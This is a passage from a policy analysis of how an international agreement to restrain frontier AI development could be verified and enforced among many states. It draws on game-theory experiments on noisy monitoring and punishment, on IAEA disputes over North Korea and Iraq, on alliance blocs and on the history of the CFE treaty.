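| Low noise | 1.4 standard deviations | 95% | 77% |
| Medium noise | 0.35 standard deviations | 49% | 70% |
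| High noise | 0.14 standard deviations | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | None | 0% | 27% |
| New partner every round | Perfectly clear | 0% | 42% |

Cooperation fell as noise rose, but much less than the theory predicts. In the medium-noise version, a cheat shifted the signal by about as much as a cheat in a group of eleven states shifted the worldwide chip count in the earlier example. Two players with evidence that poor still earned 70 per cent of what was possible.

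Part of this success was unrelated to monitoring. Players who changed partners every round had no selfish reason to cooperate, yet they still earned 42 per cent, about the same as those who faced high noise. Aoyagi and Fréchette had picked payoffs that earlier research associated with a lot of cooperation. The gap between 70 and 42 per cent is a better measure of the effect of the noisy signal and a shared future. That gap might have been much smaller with a temptation of 1, as in the calculations for two states.

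In all but one version of the game, the strategy that best fitted most players' choices was to cooperate if the latest number was above some level and defect if it was below. Players therefore usually defected briefly after a bad reading and cooperated again after a good one. Even without noise, 43 per cent of players whose partner defected while they cooperated still cooperated in the next round.

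Players also needed practice to adjust to noise. In their first game with a new partner they cooperated about equally at every noise level, but differences appeared by the third game. By the end of a session, 85 per cent of players began by cooperating when the theory allowed cooperation, compared with 41 per cent when it didn't. Governments are unlikely to have several restraint agreements to practise on, so at first they might trust bad evidence too much or good evidence too little.

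### Why successful players overlook the first offence

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring. Players kept up some cooperation in all three cases, including private monitoring, where each received a noisy signal that the other couldn't see. When the evidence was noisy, they used more complicated and more lenient strategies, which made up for part of the damage from the noise.

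Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found something similar in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), where the noise was in the players' actions. In the main version, the computer reversed a player's intended choice one time in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended, much as a government might learn of a forbidden training run without knowing whether a company had acted alone. When the payoffs made cooperation possible, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing.

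At that error rate, two players who both mean to cooperate have a 23 per cent chance in each round that at least one choice goes wrong. If they retaliate only after the same player has defected twice in a row, the chance that errors trigger retaliation in any two consecutive rounds falls to about 3 per cent. This leniency lets a cheat defect once without punishment, which is worth a few cents in the laboratory but could be decisive in an AI race.

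Larger groups also need to be more lenient if everybody responds to each player's defections. Among twenty players with the same error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in a round is 93 per cent. If they retaliate only after the same player defects twice in a row, the chance that mistakes trigger retaliation is 27 per cent in any two rounds, which is still higher than for a pair that retaliates at once. Twenty players would need to wait for a third consecutive defection to reduce the chance to about 4 per cent.

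### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In many public-goods experiments, players can also pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. This targeted punishment usually raises contributions when everyone can see who gave what, but in short games it often costs the group more than the extra contributions bring in. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) showed that over 50 rounds the gains outweighed the costs, because once players expected free riders to be punished, they seldom had to punish anyone.

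Noise can reverse the benefit of punishment. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni (2010) gave players inaccurate information about each other's contributions. Players still punished heavily, even when the information was very unreliable. Unless the noise was slight, punishment failed to establish cooperation and left players poorer than they would have been without it.

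In the targeted agreements described earlier, a false alarm does limited damage because the other members lose nothing when they exclude one state. Those calculations left out two kinds of damage that occur in laboratory games: punishers pay for each punishment, and a player who is punished despite contributing has less reason to contribute next time.

Harsher punishment can help to some extent. In one experiment with groups of three playing 50 rounds, the public record wrongly showed one contribution in ten as missing. Players could pay one unit to take three units from another player in one version, or six in another. With accurate records, groups earned more on average when the available punishment was harsher. With the faulty record, groups with the milder punishment earned less than groups with none. Groups with the harsher punishment earned about as much as groups with none, because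 they cooperated more but also lost more to punishment. For states, harsher measures such as sabotage carry a risk of war, which would probably cancel any such gain.

Who decides on punishment seems to matter more. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2019) compared players who punished on their own initiative with groups that decided by majority vote. Voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings, whether records were accurate or noisy, mainly because it stopped individuals from punishing people who had contributed, which some players do out of spite or revenge. Baker and colleagues' proposal that several parties should have to approve an enforcement action would work similarly. The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a weaker parallel, because either of its first two members could apparently block an inspection of itself.

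Punishment does not seem to fail simply because a group is large. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* compared groups of four with groups of forty. Punishment worked at least as well in the larger groups when each contribution brought every member the same benefit as in the smaller ones, but less well when the benefit per person shrank. In laboratory markets, Catherine Roux and Christian Thöni (2015) found that letting firms punish a particular rival helped them collude, and helped more in markets with more firms. The players in these experiments were willing to pay to punish others, although the theory of the volunteer's dilemma suggests that members of a large group will leave punishment to somebody else. They also had accurate evidence of who had cheated.

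None of the experiments described here varied both group size and the accuracy of the evidence. Most of those on group size gave players correct information, and those on noise used pairs or groups of three or four. For example, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) studied whether players can use correlated errors in noisy public signals, but in a two-player game. The prediction that false alarms will weaken an agreement among twenty members faster than one between two therefore rests on theory. An experiment to test it would not be hard to design. Groups of two, five and twenty could play the same game with a 2 per cent error rate for each member, once with collective punishment and once with targeted punishment.

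### Students and governments

Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014) tested whether students behave like people with more experience by having both students and managers play in markets with two and three firms. The two groups behaved alike when players could talk freely, but the managers held back output more than the students did when players could only send prepared messages. The managers were closer to the people who run real cartels, but they too were playing for themselves. A government has to satisfy its army, its companies and its voters, and any of them might object to restraint for reasons that are absent from the laboratory.

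The stakes were also small. The players in the experiment by Fonseca and colleagues earned about 15 euros each, and nobody had to fear that one defection would leave a rival permanently ahead. With so little at stake, goodwill alone produced a good deal of cooperation. It would probably produce less between governments if each expected to gain lasting military dominance by cheating, so the cooperation rates in these experiments are likely higher than an AI agreement would achieve.

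The differences between treatments are more likely to carry over to governments, which would probably also find it easier to cooperate when they can talk and harder when the evidence is worse. However, the experimenters told players in the noise experiments exactly how often the signal would be wrong, an advantage governments would lack. Two governments in an AI agreement could look at the same meter reading and disagree about how often such readings have innocent causes.

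It is harder to say whether governments would punish as readily as students do. A student may punish the wrong person out of anger and lose only a few cents. A government would take advice before imposing an embargo, and might hesitate even with good evidence because its own companies would lose sales. But an angry public might also demand a response before inspectors had finished their work.

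## Can a shared monitoring body turn private suspicion into common evidence?

In most of the calculations so far, an inspectorate sends every member the same report. But governments would also have satellites, spies and informants, and would keep much of what they learned to themselves. Under this private monitoring, a government can't tell who else has seen its evidence, so its response to a breach may look to the others like the first breach.

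### Three governments with separate evidence

Suppose France, India and Japan are all complying, and French analysts mistake a large refrigerated warehouse in India for a hidden data centre. France promised to restrain itself only while the others did, so it restarts its AI programme. Japan's analysts saw nothing odd in India, so the French restart looks to them like an unprovoked breach, and Japan restarts its own programme. India now sees two states racing for no reason it knows of and joins them, and each of the three governments believes it was responding to another.

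Relying on private evidence also gives governments more chances to be wrong. In a pact of three states, an inspectorate that judges each member once a year makes three judgements. If each government instead judges the other two, there are six. With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and independent errors, this raises the yearly chance of at least one false alarm from 6 per cent to 11 per cent. Twenty governments would make 380 judgements and almost certainly have a false alarm every year. This figure exaggerates the danger, because most of the twenty have no spy satellites and would rely on a few large intelligence services. But a pact between two states involves two judgements under either arrangement, so the extra risk comes from adding members.

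A cautious government might ignore its own evidence. Suppose France and India are the only two states, with the payoffs from the original table and δ at 0.9, and everybody notices open racing within a year. If France restrains itself and India is complying, France keeps an agreement worth 10. If India is cheating, France loses 1 this year and races from then on. If France races at once, it gets 2 this year if India was complying, and nothing afterwards. Restraint is therefore better for France unless it thinks India is at least 89 per cent likely to be cheating. In the earlier example where 1 per cent of states cheat, only 20 per cent of flagged states were cheating, so France should do nothing about the warehouse. If every government reasons like this, private evidence won't deter cheating.

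A published report changes how governments respond even if it is no more accurate than their private evidence. Suppose the agreement says that a published finding of cheating suspends restraint. Each government then expects the others to stop restraining themselves when they read the finding. The chance that France would be alone if it continued its restraint rises from 20 per cent to nearly 100, so France does best by stopping too. A state considering cheating knows in advance that a published finding would have this effect.

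### Comparing notes

For a long time economists could not show in general that cooperation survives private monitoring, mainly because players lack a common signal, according to *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016). Two papers of 1998 found a way round this. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Olivier Compte let the players tell each other what they had seen, so that the reports together could serve as a public signal. Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima did the same in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*. (Takuo Sugaya later proved that sufficiently patient players can in principle manage without talking.)

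Members must also have a reason to report honestly. The solution is to make each member's report affect only what the others receive. Suppose Japan reports on France, and a bad report makes France pay a fine to India. Japan neither gains nor loses from the fine, so it has no reason to lie. This arrangement is impossible with two members, because the fine must go either to the accuser, who could then profit by inventing breaches, or to nobody, in which case every false alarm wastes the money. A third member therefore makes honest reporting easier, and in this respect a larger agreement can be sturdier than a pact between two states.

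A reporter with nothing at stake is not very reliable, though. If Japan merely has no reason to lie, a small favour from India could give it one. Governments also usually care whether an ally or a rival is penalised. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, argue that earlier results gave too little attention to robustness. They look for agreements in which every player does strictly worse by departing from its strategy, and identify conditions under which patient players can still achieve nearly everything that cooperation allows.

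Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna studied Stigler's original problem, secret price cuts, in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016). Each firm sees only its own sales, which are a poor guide to its rival's price. When both firms keep to the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together with demand, but a secret price cut weakens that connection. If the firms tell each other their sales and start a price war when the figures don't match, they can earn more than they could under any arrangement without communicating. Nobody has to verify the reports, because a firm that has cut its price can no longer predict what its rival will report, so it doesn't know which false figure would match.

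Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm has poor sales in 50 per cent of months when its rival is honest and in 60 per cent when its rival undercuts it. Poor sales are almost useless as evidence of undercutting. But if the two firms' reports disagree in 5 per cent of honest months and 45 per cent of dishonest ones, disagreement is strong evidence that something is wrong. An AI agreement could likewise compare records from people who can't easily coordinate. Taiwan would report the chips it shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia the chips it received. An operator would declare a data centre's electricity use, and the power company would declare what it supplied. Records from different countries are more useful, because a government might control both the operator and the power company.

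From 1991 to 1995, a cartel of the main citric acid producers divided the world's sales among its members. It paid outside accountants to audit their sales reports. As in the lysine cartel, a firm that exceeded its quota was supposed to buy from the others, so it had a reason to understate its sales. The accountants could not punish anyone, but they gave suspicious rivals one set of figures to argue from. Harrington and Skrzypacz think that firms' incentives to report sales truthfully need more study, although they note that the lysine producers acted as if each other's figures were accurate.

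### What a monitoring body adds

Besides checking what member states declare, a monitoring body could combine evidence from several governments, investigate before raising an alarm, apply the same standard to every state and publish a single finding. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that an internationally accepted way of checking developers' claims could help build a common, trusted source of information about AI.

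Pooling helps most when each government's evidence is weak. Suppose cheating shifts one intelligence service's estimate by only one standard deviation. If that service accepts a 2 per cent risk of a false alarm, it catches 15 per cent of cheats. A body that averages three independent estimates catches 37 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, and one that averages nine catches 83 per cent.

These gains depend on the services having separate sources. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, perhaps because they all trust the same defector, nine services catch only 24 per cent. A government that received nine matching reports might not realise that they were not independent. The monitoring body could recognise this if the services disclosed their sources, but that is usually the information they are least willing to share.

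Investigation lets the body look for weak signs of cheating without raising an alarm each time. In the earlier example, a very sensitive test flagged 10 per cent of complying states and 80 per cent of cheating ones each year. Used alone, that test would ruin an agreement among twenty states. Suppose instead that the body keeps the test result confidential and sends inspectors, who wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false alarms and confirm 80 per cent of the breaches the test flagged. If the two checks are independent, the body accuses only 0.5 per cent of complying states a year and still catches 64 per cent of cheating ones.

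The table shows what this does for twenty states that all return to racing after an alarm, with δ at 0.9.

| Method | Complying states accused | Cheats caught in time | Expected life if all comply | Largest g it deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original single test | 2% | 50% | 3 years | 0.74 |
| Sensitive test alone | 10% | 80% | 1 year | 0.1 |
| Sensitive test, then inspection | 0.5% | 64% | 10 years | 2.8 |
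| The same, but a quarter of the cheats finish first | 0.5% | 48% | 10 years | 2.1 |

The second check lowers the detection rate, because inspectors fail to confirm a fifth of the breaches that the first test found. It also takes time. The last row shows the results if a quarter of the cheats the inspectors would have exposed complete their projects during the investigation. The agreement still does much better than it does with a single test. But late in the pause that Gan models, a follower can catch up in under six months, so an investigation that took four or five months would remove most of the benefit.

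Inspectors would investigate about two false leads a year across the twenty states. That seems manageable, since Scher and colleagues would allow up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each country.

A common standard matters because governments can read the same evidence differently. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that states agree in advance on which warning signs should lead to a slowdown, such as unusual increases in compute use or AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Wagman, who formerly led Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough to outweigh the gains. Agreeing on the signs early also helps because no government yet knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

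The body can also announce that a state has complied. If France had taken its suspicions about the warehouse to such a body, inspectors could have visited the building and told all three governments what was in it.

### More members can mean more observers

New members add data centres to inspect, but they also bring evidence. The Netherlands would know where ASML's engineers service chipmaking machines. Taiwan would know who ordered chips, and Malaysia would know who was building data centres there. The calculation with nine intelligence services shows how much such evidence could help if the sources are independent. A member with no relevant industry and no intelligence service would contribute little useful evidence.

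How evidence of cheating spreads among states also matters. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who can observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network. Regardless of the number of players, patient players can sustain the full range of cooperative outcomes if and only if the network is 2-connected, which means that removing any one player would leave the rest connected. If Singapore were the only state that could observe Malaysia and report to the others, it could hide Malaysia's cheating by keeping quiet, but not if Indonesia could also observe Malaysia and report it.

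A monitoring body gives members many new routes for sharing evidence, but if all the evidence passes through its headquarters, a failure there cuts everyone off. Members would be safer if they could also exchange evidence directly.

### North Korea's waste sites

In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency turned one member's intelligence into something close to common evidence. North Korea had told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that it had done so several times over a longer period. Two undeclared sites nearby seemed to hold waste that could settle the question, but North Korea said they were military and refused to open them.

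The United States had satellite photographs of the sites indicating that North Korea had tried to disguise one. In February, the agency showed the photographs to its Board of Governors, made up of about 35 member states, at a closed meeting. A few days later, the board called on North Korea to accept special inspections at both sites within a month. North Korea refused, objected to the use of intelligence from a hostile state, and soon gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

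The objection was reasonable in general, because a government at odds with North Korea had chosen which pictures to supply. But the board didn't have to take the American account on trust, because the agency's own samples already contradicted the declaration. The photographs suggested where to look for an explanation. In April the board referred the matter to the UN Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against. Scher and colleagues cite the episode as a precedent for their proposal, in which members would also give intelligence to a central body.

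The agency had produced a finding that most of its members accepted, but it couldn't make North Korea allow the inspections, and they never took place.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Ten years later, a powerful member did not accept what inspectors reported from inside Iraq. In November 2002, the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent inspectors back. The IAEA looked for a nuclear programme. A separate UN commission under Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean dispute, looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles.

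In February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented American intelligence to the council. Much of what he said about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up the story. Powell also cited other sources, but they gave much less independent support than they seemed to. This is the danger in the example of nine services that all trust the same defector.

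On 7 March, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. Blix had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but he could not yet account for everything Iraq was known to have made, and he asked for a few more months. The United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later. American investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

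The inspectors had not cleared Iraq. Proving that a country has no hidden weapons is much harder than finding some, and Iraq had obstructed earlier inspections for years. The American government also had motives for the war apart from the evidence. Still, the inspectors had publicly and correctly doubted the nuclear claims, and this did not stop the invasion.

A common finding probably helped other governments decide what to do. France and Germany relied on the inspections when they argued against the Iraq war. If a small state in a twenty-state restraint agreement resumed racing over a false alarm, such a finding might keep the other nineteen from following it. If the United States resumed racing because it wrongly suspected China, proof of China's innocence would help little, since China would then face an actual American breach.

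### Who would gather, see and judge the evidence on AI?

Proposed monitoring bodies for AI differ mainly in how centralised they are. The draft by Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body with a division that collects information from inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence. The United States and China would also run their own verification efforts. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run above the monitoring threshold in writing before it started, and be present at the run. For those runs, at least, the two governments would share most of the evidence from the beginning.

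Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and be able to verify what the others were doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. There would be no single global regulator. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. The interview also claims that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the plan's team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

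Baker and colleagues describe ways to produce evidence but leave the choice of institution open, and some of these methods could work with or without a central body. For example, both sides would examine a device before fitting it to a data centre's network, so that neither had to trust equipment the other had built. They could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a small group of computers that both had physically secured. Each government would then have reason to believe the result, even if no international official announced it.

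The proposals also differ in who would see the evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Other members would see sensitive material only if the Executive Council, initially made up of those two states, chose to share it. The two largest members would therefore have the same evidence, while the others would mostly depend on what those two told them. If Japan and South Korea disagreed about a suspicious data centre, they might still be in the position of France and Japan in the first example.

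The rule against filtering could also discourage the two largest members from contributing. Suppose an American spy reports a secret data centre in China. If the United States gives the report to the technical body, the body apparently has to pass it on to China, which might identify the spy. The same could happen to a Chinese engineer who contacted the body as a whistleblower. But the draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities and other confidential information, so the two provisions conflict. Until the drafters settled which one prevails, the United States would probably keep its best evidence about China to itself.

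Plan A's rule of total research transparency would let outsiders see nearly anything an AI company's own researchers can see, apart from model weights, customer data and a few other secrets. An employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks this would make checking compliance almost trivial. Researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to notice a breach.

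METR's experience suggests how much secrecy can weaken an assessment. It recently asked several AI companies about the risk of losing control of their systems. It had to justify each question beforehand, and the companies could redact their answers. For months, only a few METR employees could discuss everything the companies had told them. When a wider group saw the material, its members raised many considerations the first group had missed. A monitoring body whose experts worked in similar isolation might also miss important considerations, with more serious consequences.

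The institution proposed in the September Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is the least defined. The Call doesn't specify whether the institution would receive intelligence or whether it could find that a state had broken a rule. But the expertise the Call proposes for every region would let more governments judge a finding for themselves. Neither the draft by Scher and colleagues nor the report by Baker and colleagues treats this as a main aim.

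### Inspections that expose too much

States may refuse inspections because even honest inspectors could learn too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control has been historically rare because monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it puts the state in danger. If no level of monitoring can do both, rivals keep arming even when each would benefit from a deal. Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and Soviet Union in the Cold War. They calculate that these three contests account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries.

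Iraq had reason to fear exposure. In 1999, a month after the United States bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

AI inspections could expose secrets such as model weights, training methods and the military uses of a data centre. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year to a state, but inspections expose secrets worth 0.4 a year. The state then gains only 0.6 a year from the agreement, so cheating that would bring it 1 is worth 1.67 times the agreement's yearly value instead of equal to it. More thorough inspections would catch more cheating, but they would also expose more secrets, giving each state more reason to cheat or leave.

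Adding members raises the risk of a leak if they all receive the details. If each government has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking a confidential report, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent with two members and 18 per cent with twenty. The citric acid producers faced a similar problem, and audited totals were enough for them. A monitoring body could likewise withhold the underlying data from most members and tell them only whether a site had passed. Those members would then have to trust the body more, because they could not check its reasoning.

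Some technical methods reveal little sensitive information. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about limiting how fast data can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry answers to users' questions but is too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run spread across many sites. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the code. A chip that reports its position might also disclose only its general location. These methods cover only declared chips, so a state would still have to let inspectors into suspected secret sites, which are likely to include military ones.

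Plan A would make most research public, so that inspections have fewer secrets to expose. Planned Obsolescence points out that companies would then lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It predicts that governments will settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors.

Sharing research could also make cheating more tempting. One commenter on *AI 2040* considered a scheme in which American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. If somebody discovered a far more efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and each could use it secretly. Plan A tries to slow down such discoveries, but if one happened anyway, total transparency would mean that every other government learned of it too.

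### Who controls the monitors?

A monitoring body can produce common evidence only if members believe it is impartial, but its largest members usually fund it. In April 2002, the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, head of the international organisation that inspects chemical weapons, and threatened the organisation's funding. Member states voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

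The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be even more dependent, because the Executive Council would appoint its Director-General, could recall them at any time, and would provide the budget. Each council member could also veto the body's decisions. At the start, the United States and China could therefore each restrain a director who favoured the other, but neither would have much reason to protect one who annoyed them both, for example by supporting a smaller member's complaint.

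The consensus rule that could let China block an inspection of its own sites could also let it block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The IAEA's board decides by majority, so it could refer North Korea to the Security Council over China's objection. But the United States and China would be unlikely to join a body where smaller states could outvote them on matters they considered vital to their security.

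A partial remedy is to require the technical body to send all members a factual report within, say, ten days of an inspection, whether or not the council agrees on what it means. In the Iraq dispute, Blix and ElBaradei reported to the Security Council in public, and no member could stop the others from hearing them. A veto could still prevent a joint response, but every government would know what the inspectors had found and that the others knew it too. The rule would not help if a council member had blocked the inspection itself, though the members would at least all know who had blocked it.

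## Can alliance blocs reduce many states to a few players?

If the United States answered for its partners and China for its own, an agreement among twenty states might work like a pact between two. Each bloc would accept limits jointly and deal with the other as one party. If activity at a data centre in Japan looked suspicious, China would complain to the United States, which would either explain the activity or make Japan stop it.

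In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply a similar idea to hardware. They propose fitting AI chips with a security processor that can prove what the chip has done or limit what it does. Rivals that distrust each other's engineering could put two of these processors in every device, one made by each bloc, and have the device lock itself if the two disagree. This would be most feasible with very few blocs, ideally two, whose members trust each other. Other states could also rely on the device, provided they believed the blocs were not colluding.

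### What a leader would have to do

Washington would need to learn of a secret Japanese project early and have some means of stopping it, such as cutting off chips or threatening to withdraw military protection. It would also have to accept that China might treat a Japanese breach as an American one, even if nobody in Washington had known about it. A president may find that hard to accept, because a breach by one company in Osaka could then cause the agreement to collapse.

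Suppose two leaders have nine partners each, and inspectors again flag 2 per cent of complying states and 50 per cent of cheating ones each year. If a flag on any of the twenty states still sends them all back to racing, forming blocs changes nothing. The agreement lasts about three years and deters a temptation of at most 0.74, as it did without blocs.

Blocs help only if each leader deals with inspectors' flags on its own partners, so that only a flag on a leader ends the agreement. The leaders are then like two states with no partners, and their agreement lasts 25 years on average and withstands a temptation of 3.12. If leaders permanently exclude partners that are flagged, they deter a partner's temptation of up to 3.66.

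Some false alarms about partners would still turn into disputes between the blocs. If one in ten did, the agreement would last about 14 years, and the limit for the leaders would fall to about 2.5.

A leader that can settle false alarms privately can also hide real breaches. It might even welcome a partner's forbidden project, since it could share the results and deny having known about the work. If leaders punish only half of the breaches that inspectors find, the limit for partners falls from 3.66 to 1.75. If they punish one in five, it falls to 0.6, and a partner with a temptation of 1 would cheat. The other bloc could not easily tell an honest leader from a protective one, because both would report that they had investigated and found nothing. One remedy would be for each bloc to reopen a random sample of the other's closed cases.

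In a pact between two states, a state that has complied knows that the other took any missing chips. Blocs also lose this advantage, because a bloc's leader can be sure only that its own state complied. If each of the other nineteen states is equally likely to have taken the chips, there is a 47 per cent chance that the culprit is one of the leader's nine partners.

### Is a large bloc easier to watch?

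A worldwide chip count can more easily catch a bloc that cheats as a whole than a single state that cheats alone. In the earlier example, a bloc with half of the members' chips could hide 100,000, and the count would deter a temptation of up to 3.7, compared with 0.14 for one of twenty separate states. But a bloc member that cheats alone still hides only 10,000 chips, so the count deters it no better than it would a separate state.

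A bloc may also have more to lose than a single state from a return to racing. In Barrett's model, a state that restrains itself gives up 1.5 and brings every member, including itself, a safety benefit of 1, so a state acting alone would rather race. A bloc of ten that decides jointly counts the benefit to all ten, so it loses 1.5 and gains 10 from each member's restraint. It would therefore restrain itself without any threat from outside. However, if governments see AI as a prize, a bigger bloc also has a better chance of winning it, and so may have less to fear from a return to racing.

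### How the United States policed its allies

The United States has twice stopped close partners from building nuclear weapons. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. In 1975, his government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. American officials threatened the financing of a South Korean power reactor and the wider security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

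Taiwan started work on nuclear weapons after China tested a bomb in 1964. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, but it later resumed the work in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and American officials then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

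The United States could both monitor the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes and punish the two governments, because they relied on it for protection and nuclear supplies. It still missed some South Korean experiments. Scientists there separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, and their government reported neither experiment until 2004. American threats might also be less effective at restraining AI development, because the United States now depends on both South Korea and Taiwan for its AI chips.

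Washington treated Pakistan more gently. From 1985, American law made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this until 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. The United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan fighters who opposed Soviet troops. Bush refused to certify in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. China would have good reason to fear this kind of leniency in an AI agreement.

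### Inspectors who belong to the bloc

A bloc can also police its members through a common institution. Euratom, which six Western European countries created by treaty in 1957, now covers all 27 members of the European Union. Its inspectors check civil nuclear material in every member state. If a company breaks the rules, the European Commission can take away its nuclear material or put the company under outside administration for up to four months.

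During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected to relying on Euratom because Western Europe would have been inspecting itself. Euratom and the IAEA settled the matter in a 1973 agreement. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA verifies their findings, partly through its own inspections.

A similar arrangement for AI could resolve many false alarms inside a bloc without requiring outsiders to trust the bloc's own findings. European inspectors might explain most of the odd meter readings in German or Dutch data centres, while a global body checked their work. But Euratom does not inspect French military material, and an AI bloc would probably want the same exemption for its military data centres, where a forbidden project would be easiest to hide.

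### The treaty that limited two blocs

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe put the bloc idea into practice by dividing 22 states into two groups with equal arms limits. Sixteen NATO states and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each group could have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

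Each bloc divided its allowance among its members, and every state told all the others its maximum. No single state could hold more than about a third of the weapons in the whole area. Further limits applied in the far north and south to make encirclement harder. The blocs simplified the bargaining over totals, but inspectors still had to check each state separately.

The first serious dispute came within months. The Soviet Union claimed that weapons it had transferred to naval units did not count towards its limits. Other signatories objected, and in June 1991 Moscow agreed to offset the weapons with cuts elsewhere.

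The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the treaty had come into force. The successor states with territory in the treaty area had to divide the Soviet allowance among themselves, and they agreed on the division in May 1992. The treaty took effect that November and eventually had 30 parties, according to the American nonprofit NTI. By 1997, its members had eliminated 58,000 weapons systems and carried out about 3,000 inspections, according to the German peace research institute IFSH.

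However, the two groups no longer matched the alliances. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia joined in 2004, but the treaty still counted their weapons in the eastern group. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also joined in 2004, and the treaty did not cover them.

Russia complained that NATO's enlargement could take the alliance above the agreed limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) calls this argument false, because the limits applied to the treaty's western group, which never included the newer NATO members. This is legally correct, but it also means the equal ceilings no longer measured the balance between Russia and NATO, which was their purpose.

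In November 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with limits for individual states and territories. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Moldova and Georgia, and the adapted treaty never came into force. Russia argued that it had done enough and suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007.

In 2011, the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia information about their forces and stopped accepting Russian inspections, but they continued to apply the treaty among the remaining parties. This response kept the treaty in operation for another twelve years, though without Russia, the state NATO most wanted to limit. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, as Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed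 Forces in Europe* (2023) reports.

NATO responded as a bloc. Interfax's *NATO countries suspend operation of CFE Treaty* reports that, on the day of the withdrawal, NATO said its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary because it was unsustainable for them to comply while Russia did not. The suspension took effect a month later.

The collapse of the Warsaw Pact only partly explains this ending. The treaty outlasted the Pact by more than thirty years, and Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine would have strained any agreement. But once states had changed sides, the best fix the parties could find was to limit each state individually. An AI agreement with quotas for blocs would need a rule for such changes from the start. For example, if the United Arab Emirates moved from an American bloc to a Chinese one, its chips might have to count towards China's quota.

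### Do arms races reduce to pairs?

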